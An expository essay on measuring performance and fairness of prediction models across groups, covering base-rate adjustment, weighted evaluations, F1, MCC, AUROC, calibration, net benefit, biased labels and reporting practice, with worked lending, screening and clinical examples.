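Performance can differ between groups even when their base rates are equal. Suppose a model knows every applicant's true chance of repaying and approves everyone above 50%. In one group, half the people have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. In another, half have a 60% chance and half have a 40% chance. Both base rates are 50%, but accuracy and F1 are both 0.90 in the first group and 0.60 in the second, and MCC is 0.80 in the first and 0.20 in the second. The second group's scores are lower because its outcomes are harder to predict, and no model with the same information could be more accurate.

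Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analyse such cases systematically. They show that models which predict as well as possible for every group generally do not perform equally well across groups, even with unlimited, representative data. What explains the difference depends on how the groups differ:

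- Under covariate shift, people with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome in both groups, but the groups have different mixes of features. The example with four chances of repaying is of this kind.
- Under label shift, the groups have different base rates, but people with the same label have the same mix of features. If the model does not use group membership, its TPR and FPR are equal, as in the example with groups A and B.
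- In the other cases they study, neither the features nor the label alone explains the difference. For a model that predicts as well as possible for each group, the distribution of its risk scores does.

Their weighted evaluation tests such an explanation. A researcher chooses a control variable (the features, the label or the risk score) and weights everyone in the population so that this variable has the same distribution as in one group. The researcher then compares the model's performance on the weighted population with its performance on that group.

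The combined population has 600 people who would repay and 1,400 who would default. To match group B, with the label as the control variable, each person who would repay gets a weight of 100/600, and each person who would default gets 900/1,400. The weighted population has 100 people who would repay and 900 who would default, like group B, with 80 true positives and 180 false positives. Its F1 is 0.44, the same as group B's, so the difference in base rates explains the whole gap.

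If the model found only 60% of the good applicants in group B, group B's F1 would be 0.35, and the same weighting would give the population an F1 of 0.43. The base rate does not explain the remaining difference of 0.08. This difference understates the contrast with group A because the population includes group B.

The formal analysis covers only metrics that average a score over individuals, so it does not apply to F1 or MCC. Weighting the four counts by label, as here, still works for both metrics because it gives the whole population the same base rate as the group. However, the result adds little to a direct comparison of TPR and FPR, since no gap remains if both rates are equal.

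Pfohl and colleagues tried the approach on two prediction tasks from US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in features explained more of the performance gaps in predicting an income above $50,000 than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. In the insurance task, knowing a person's group improved predictions for nearly all groups, which suggests that people with the same recorded features had different chances of enrolment depending on their group.

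A weighted evaluation can hide a model's faults. Suppose a lender has little data about self-employed people, predicts badly for them, and has many self-employed applicants in one group. Controlling for employment type removes the gap between the groups, because the model is equally bad for self-employed people in both. The group with more self-employed applicants still gets worse predictions, which better data could improve. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using weighted evaluations together with ordinary comparisons between groups. Their analysis assumes that the labels are correct and that accurate prediction serves the fairness goal, which would be doubtful for the employment bureau with biased records.

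### Adjusting for base rates

A simpler adjustment is to give every group the same base rate before calculating the metric. In *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) did this for models that recognise objects in photographs. For each object, they sampled the photographs so that every group had five without the object for every one with it. Their main metric was average precision for each object.

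Adjusting for base rates can reveal a disparity as well as remove one. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the adjustment changed many of the differences in performance between photographs of men and women. CLIP had seemed better at recognising umbrellas and dresses in photographs of women, but those differences shrank or disappeared. For earrings and helmets, the difference changed direction. Across all objects, the original evaluation found no significant difference, while the adjusted one found better performance on photographs of men.

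A similar adjustment for household photographs from different continents made many of the gaps smaller. For some objects, such as bookcases, it also changed which of two models had the larger gap.

Hall and colleagues argue that evaluators should either use TPR and FPR or fix the proportion of positives whenever they use precision. This argument is especially strong for image datasets, where the share of photographs containing, say, an umbrella depends largely on the collection method. A weakness of TPR and FPR is that they require a cut-off. Hall and colleagues chose each object's cut-off by maximising F1 on a separate part of the data, and some differences between groups in TPR and FPR appeared or disappeared when changes to the sample moved those cut-offs.

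In lending, the base rate among applicants is a real feature of the population, so a comparison that adjusts for it measures something different from one that doesn't. The original loan example shows how to separate the effect of base rates from that of error rates. F1 is 0.74 in the orange group and 0.50 in the blue group, whose base rates are 67% and 50%. If the blue group had the orange group's base rate but kept its own TPR and FPR, its F1 would be 0.53. About 0.03 of the 0.24 gap therefore comes from the base rates, and the rest comes from different error rates. For groups A and B, the same calculation attributes the entire gap to the base rates. The calculation uses the calibrated F1 described earlier, with one group's base rate as the reference value, and does not require discarding any data.

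An adjusted score does not predict performance in use. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) predicts type 2 diabetes from medical records, using data in which half the patients have the disease. The actual prevalence in the US is about 11.6%, and the paper warns that its precision values may be optimistic. A test with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 would have a precision of 0.80 on the balanced data but only 0.34 at the US prevalence.

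### Noise in the scores of small groups

Even after adjustment, a low base rate leaves few positive cases from which to estimate F1, which makes the estimate less certain. If the lender tested only 100 people from each group, about 50 people in group A's sample and 10 in group B's would repay. The approximate 95% range for F1 would be 0.80 ± 0.09 in group A and 0.44 ± 0.20 in group B, about twice as wide.

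Comparing many groups makes the problem worse, because the largest gap tends to involve groups whose scores are unusually high or low by chance. Hall and colleagues found that many of the largest gaps between continents were for objects with few photographs. They therefore excluded objects with fewer than 30 photographs in any group and estimated confidence intervals by resampling the data 250 times. Excluding rare objects makes the remaining comparisons more reliable but leaves any disparities for the excluded objects unmeasured.

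## Which performance metrics should be reported with fairness metrics

Bias mitigation researchers have catalogued fairness metrics much more carefully than performance metrics. Hort and colleagues surveyed 341 publications and found 109 different fairness metrics in the 324 that ran experiments. Statistical parity difference (SPD) was the most common, appearing in 136 publications, and 45% of publications used only one fairness metric. Hort and colleagues recommend using at least two fairness metrics but only one performance metric, such as accuracy.

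Accuracy seems to be the usual choice. Chen and colleagues (2022) report that most fairness research had measured performance by accuracy alone, and cite ten papers. Other studies used small sets of metrics that are hard to compare. One reported accuracy and F1 for the favourable class, while another reported recall and the false positive rate. Recent benchmarks also vary. ABCFair, from Defrance and colleagues, uses accuracy for decisions and AUROC for scores. FAIR-CARE reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1 but not MCC, and the 2025 study of levelling down used accuracy, macro-F1 and MCC. The range of metrics may be widening, but these papers are too few to establish a trend.

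Medical researchers neglect calibration, which measures whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The review *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) counted 184 papers that compared performance between groups, for example by accuracy or true positive rate, but only nine that assessed calibration. *Unmasking Bias in AI* (2023), a review of models built on health records, found nine studies that used fairness metrics from the confusion matrix and one that used calibration. According to the news article *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, Matos, Van Calster, Celi and colleagues found in 2026 that metrics based on a single cut-off still dominated.

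### Several metrics, or MCC first

Chen and colleagues (2023) conclude that fairness studies should not rely on accuracy alone, because F1 and MCC matter in real applications. The best argument for reporting a broad set of metrics is in their 2022 study. Researchers who create a benchmark cannot foresee who will use it, and an engineer who needs high precision on the unfavourable class cannot determine that precision from accuracy alone.

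But a long list of metrics also gives researchers more chances to emphasise the one that makes their method look best. Some metrics add little, since mitigation changes macro-F1 and MCC in nearly the same way. All 11 performance metrics in the 2022 study are calculated from the same four confusion-matrix counts, so publishing those counts would be more useful to an engineer the researchers don't know than publishing 11 averages.

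Chicco and Jurman propose leading with MCC. This avoids selective emphasis because MCC has only one version, and a lender that approves everyone still scores 0. MCC gives both kinds of error equal weight, so it is a reasonable headline figure when researchers compare methods on the same test data and know nothing about the costs of errors. It is a poor choice for comparing groups because it varies with the base rate.

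### Judging the ranking within each group

Neither proposal deals with methods that select different numbers of people. *Beyond Accuracy-Fairness* (Goethals, Calders and Martens, 2024), an earlier version of *Reranking individuals*, gives an example from Dutch census data, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high-level occupation. It compares a neural network with the meta fair classifier. The F1 and MCC values below follow from each method's accuracy and selection rate, and from the base rate, which is the share of the test data with the favourable label. The base rate must be 47.6%, because another method in the experiment selected everyone and had that accuracy.

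| | Original model | Meta fair classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 41.6% | 20.3% |
| Accuracy | 0.812 | 0.695 |
| F1, favourable class | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| MCC | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| AUROC among women | 0.884 | 0.890 |
| AUROC among men | 0.848 | 0.852 |

The meta fair classifier ranks people within each sex slightly better than the original model does, but it scores much worse on accuracy, F1 and MCC because of its cut-off. When Goethals and colleagues used both models to select the same share of top-ranked people from each group, the meta fair classifier was at least as accurate at every share they tried.

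They therefore propose that developers first find the model that most accurately ranks people within each group, as measured by AUROC. Developers would then select the highest-ranked people from each group, in numbers that satisfy both the fairness criterion and the organisation's capacity. A college that has room for 10% of its applicants and wants statistical parity would admit the top 10% of each group.

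AUROC can also reveal a technical fault. On the law-school data, the meta fair classifier had an AUROC of 0.122, far worse than random guessing. Reversing its ranking would give 0.878, almost the same as the original model's 0.882, so its scores were probably reversed.

The proposal has practical limits. To apply it, an organisation needs to know each person's protected attribute, and Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that treating otherwise identical people differently because of it may be unlawful. AUROC also covers the entire ranking, including the order of applicants who have no chance of selection. A college that admits 10% of applicants would find the precision of its top 10% in each group more useful.

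Ranking measures can also understate the performance of methods designed to produce decisions. ABCFair includes a post-processing method, error parity, that sets a separate cut-off for each group. In predicting public health insurance coverage, with groups defined by a binary protected attribute, its AUROC was about 70%, compared with 81% for a model without mitigation. Its accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 78.8%, so a user who only needs decisions would lose no accuracy by using it.

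Some theoretical work supports combining one good ranking with separate cut-offs. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) replace accuracy with the decision maker's utility, meaning the total value of its correct and incorrect decisions. They look for decision rules that no other rule can beat on both utility and fairness. For a wide range of fairness metrics, these rules apply a separate cut-off for each group to people's probability of success. However, some fairness metrics lead to rules that select people below a cut-off instead of above it, so taking the top-ranked people in each group is not always optimal. In one of their examples, a model trained without the protected attribute implicitly applies different cut-offs to the two groups.

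### Calibration and the value of decisions

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject F1, MCC and accuracy as main measures. A journal version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They judge 32 measures by two criteria:

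- A measure should be proper, which means that no model can expect a better score than one with the correct probabilities.
- It should either describe statistical performance only or take proper account of the costs of errors.

Seventeen measures meet both criteria, and F1 is the only one that meets neither.

Their case study shows why the first criterion matters. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. There were 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX predicted. When they corrected the probabilities and kept the recommended cut-off of 10%, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy, F1 and MCC all got markedly worse.

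A cut-off of 10% implies accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated. Higher probabilities put more women above the cut-off, so the model missed fewer cancers but recommended more unnecessary surgery. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equally, so it favours correct probabilities only at a cut-off of 50%. Van Calster and colleagues put the corresponding cut-off for F1 at the base rate, but Lipton and colleagues proved that it is half the highest achievable F1. Both figures are far above 10% here.

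Their alternative is net benefit, which builds the cost of errors into the score. For N people and a cut-off of t,

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) · t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX had 414 true positives and 164 false positives, and t/(1 − t) is 1/9. Its net benefit is 0.463 − 0.183/9 = 0.443. Advanced surgery for everyone would have a net benefit of 0.485 − 0.515/9 = 0.428, and advanced surgery for nobody would have a net benefit of 0. Multiplying the difference of 0.014 between the model and surgery for everyone by nine converts it to unnecessary operations avoided. Per 100 women, using ADNEX is worth as much as avoiding 13 unnecessary advanced operations without missing any cancers.

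Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of reasonable cut-offs, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the outcome. Researchers can also report recall or precision as descriptive measures. A calibration plot for each group can help assess fairness.

This advice is hard to apply to the standard fairness benchmarks. Adult and Compas don't specify misclassification costs, so researchers would have to invent any cut-off based on them. Post-processing methods that flip decisions also don't produce new probabilities to calibrate. Without known costs, researchers can still calculate net benefit at several plausible cut-offs. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries suggested cut-offs ranging from 5% to 40%.

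Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection. They argue that even a well-calibrated model can harm patients. If a model predicts that some patients will do badly despite treatment, doctors may stop treating them. Those patients then do badly, which makes the model look accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues want evaluations to focus on how a model changes treatment decisions and patients' outcomes. That is the right test for a deployed system, but researchers cannot run it on a benchmark dataset.

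### When the recorded labels are wrong

All these positions rely on the recorded labels. *Exploring Bias and Prediction Metrics to Characterise the Fairness of Machine Learning* (2024), a review of public health research, points out that both performance and fairness metrics assume an accurate "ground truth". Goethals and colleagues likewise say that biased labels would invalidate AUROC as well as accuracy.

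Suppose an employer assesses 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group are suitable for the job. The employer wrongly records 20 of the suitable women as unsuitable. One model largely reproduces these records, while a fairer one treats suitable women like suitable men.

| | People | Original model selects | Fairer model selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable men | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Unsuitable men | 50 | 5 | 5 |
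| Suitable women, recorded as suitable | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Suitable women, recorded as unsuitable | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Unsuitable women | 50 | 3 | 5 |

The better model depends on which labels the researcher uses:

| | Original, by the records | Fairer, by the records | Original, by true suitability | Fairer, by true suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| F1, suitable | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
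| MCC | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| SPD | −0.18 | 0 | −0.18 | 0 |
| EOD | 0 | 0 | −0.32 | 0 |
| AOD | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0 |

When computed from the recorded labels, accuracy, F1 and MCC are all higher for the original model, so switching from one to another would not reveal the problem. EOD shows the two models as equally fair, and AOD shows the fairer model as less fair. Only SPD, which does not use the labels, gives the same result in both cases.

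ABCFair provides some evidence of such a reversal. One of its datasets covers 856 school students and has two sets of labels: people's guesses about how the students would do, and the students' actual results. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results, and the methods with the best trade-offs on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The dataset is small, and the actual results may also reflect some bias, but it directly tests whether findings based on biased labels hold for less biased ones, which most benchmarks have to assume.

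Chen and colleagues (2022) defend the use of SPD in research by arguing that whether the bias in the data is justified does not matter when evaluating mitigation methods. The ABCFair result suggests that it does matter when comparing the methods' performance, since their ranking changed with the labels.

Researchers who have only the suspect labels can still examine the cases on which two models disagree. If the fairer model in the example selects everyone the original selects, the two disagree only about the 18 extra women it selects. Every other label, right or wrong, affects the accuracy of both models equally. The employer could reassess those 18 women, and the fairer model would be more accurate if at least ten of them were suitable. This takes much less work than relabelling the entire dataset, but it requires someone whose judgement is better than the original records.

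### Reporting guidelines

In medicine, Van Calster and colleagues tell researchers who study prediction models to follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting a study's aims, methods, results and interpretation. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of such models and their risk of bias. "Bias" here includes flaws in a study's design, so a model with a low risk of bias is not necessarily fair.

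Medical practice is stricter about sample size than fairness research is. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome class. If researchers applied this to each group, a group with a base rate of 10% would need 1,000 to 2,000 people in the test data. A 30% test split of the German dataset contains only about 90 people with bad credit, which is below the recommended minimum even before the data are divided by sex or age.

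Besides the minimum numbers of metrics, the survey by Hort and colleagues recommends that fairness benchmarks use at least three datasets, about ten repetitions, and published numerical results. Publishing the numerical results matters especially when a paper presents them as bar charts, because readers cannot recover exact values from the charts.

### Advertising with a fixed budget

The advertiser in Chen and colleagues' example wants to reach people on low incomes and can pay for a fixed number of views. Suppose 75,000 of 100,000 users have low incomes and the budget covers 10,000 views, each for a different user. If all 10,000 views go to people on low incomes, the campaign is perfect, but its accuracy is only 0.35 because the other 65,000 people on low incomes don't see the ad. Its F1-score for the low-income class is 0.24.

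The advertiser needs the precision among the 10,000 people who see the advertisement. Because the number of views is fixed, F1, MCC and accuracy would rank campaigns in the same order, but precision is easier to interpret because it is the share of viewers who belong to the target group. The advertiser should also report the 75% precision that random targeting would achieve. Precision at a model's default cut-off would be irrelevant if that cut-off put 80,000 users in the low-income class.

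Fairness requires a separate calculation. Suppose 45,000 of the people on low incomes are women and 30,000 are men, and the campaign reaches 3,000 of those women and 6,000 of those men. Its precision is 90%, but it reaches 7% of the low-income women and 20% of the low-income men. These are the true positive rates of the two groups, with low income as the positive class.

### Screening for a disease

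Chen and colleagues suggest aiming for high recall in disease detection, since a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm. But a test that flags everyone has perfect recall. Van Calster and colleagues also object to fixed targets such as "at least 90%", because the cut-off needed to reach them could vary widely with the prevalence and the false positive rate.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have a disease, and a screening model flags 80 of them and 400 healthy people. Its accuracy is 0.958, lower than the 0.990 from flagging nobody, and its F1-score is 0.28. If doctors think it worth examining anyone with a risk of at least 2%, they accept up to 49 needless examinations for each case found. The model's net benefit is then 80 − 400/49, or about 72 cases per 10,000 people, compared with 0 for flagging nobody and about −102 for flagging everyone.

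Calibration matters here because errors in the probabilities change who gets examined. If the model understates the risk by half in one group, it flags people in that group only when their true risk reaches 4%. *fairmetrics* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) describes a commercial algorithm for selecting US patients for extra care that was less well calibrated for Black patients, who got fewer referrals than equally ill white patients.

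A screening study should therefore report recall, calibration, and the number of unnecessary examinations per case found for each group. It can also report each group's net benefit, but comparing these values between groups does not directly measure fairness, because the highest possible net benefit equals the group's prevalence. Even a perfect model will have a lower net benefit in a group with less disease. It is more useful to compare the model's net benefit within each group with that of examining everyone or nobody.

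### Deciding who gets credit

A lender cares about profit, which depends on the cost of a default. Here are the results for the two groups in the original loan example, where a repaid loan earns one unit:

| | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Profit per applicant if a default costs 1 unit | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Profit per applicant if a default costs 2 units | 0.20 | 0 |
| Profit per applicant if a default costs 5 units | −0.20 | −0.30 |

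Profit per applicant is net benefit with repayment as the positive class and the cost of a default in place of t/(1 − t). If a default costs two units, the model earns the lender nothing from blue applicants, which is no better financially than refusing them all. An accuracy of 0.60 does not show this. If a default costs five units, the lender would do better to refuse everyone or raise its cut-off.

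Profit also matters in discrimination lawsuits, where, according to Wilms and Heitz, one question is whether the decision maker could have achieved its goal with less inequality. To answer it, a court has to compare alternatives by how well they meet the lender's actual goal, which accuracy often measures poorly.

Wilms and Heitz let the value of a decision to the person affected depend on both the decision and the outcome. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower, a default −1 and a refusal 0. The average benefit is then 0.33 for orange applicants and 0.10 for blue ones. The lender could reduce SPD to 0 by approving 12 more blue applicants. If it chose them at random from those it had refused, about five would repay and seven would default. Reaching an SPD of 0 this way would lower blue applicants' average benefit to 0.05.

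A credit study should report profit under several plausible costs of default and, for each group, the share of applicants who would repay that get a loan and the share of approved borrowers who default. A lender with a fixed lending budget should compare models at the number of loans it can make. Lenders also observe repayment only for people they have lent to, so labels are missing for everyone else.

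### What readers need to recompute the metrics

A paper can meet most of these needs by publishing a confusion matrix for each group, with the cut-off and the definition of the positive class. The matrix also gives the base rate, (TP + FN)/N. Readers can use this information to calculate accuracy, every version of F1, MCC, SPD, EOD, AOD and the profit for any cost of default.

Smith and colleagues' example shows how much readers can learn from a few numbers for each group. They trained a model on 700 hospital patients to predict death within 28 days (the positive class) and tested it on 1,076 others, with a cut-off of 0.41. The last three rows are calculated from the published rates, so they are approximate.

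| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Share of deaths missed | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| FPR | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Selection rate | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Base rate | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| F1, death | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| MCC | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Accuracy is almost the same for both sexes, but the model misses 62% of deaths among men and 38% among women. Smith and colleagues' software also calculates confidence intervals by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the test data and recalculating each metric). The 95% interval for the difference in missed deaths runs from −0.39 to −0.09, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.05 to 0.03.

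Bootstrapping a test set measures the uncertainty from its limited number of people, but not how much the results would change if researchers retrained the model on different data. A study with 20 or 50 runs should therefore publish the confusion matrices for each run. Averages are not enough, because the average of 50 F1-scores generally differs from the F1-score of the average counts.

Readers need each person's predicted probability, true label and group to calculate AUROC, calibration or net benefit at other cut-offs, because confusion matrices at a single cut-off are not sufficient. Van Calster and colleagues published the predicted risk and true outcome for all 894 women in the ADNEX study, so readers can calculate other metrics or apply other cut-offs.
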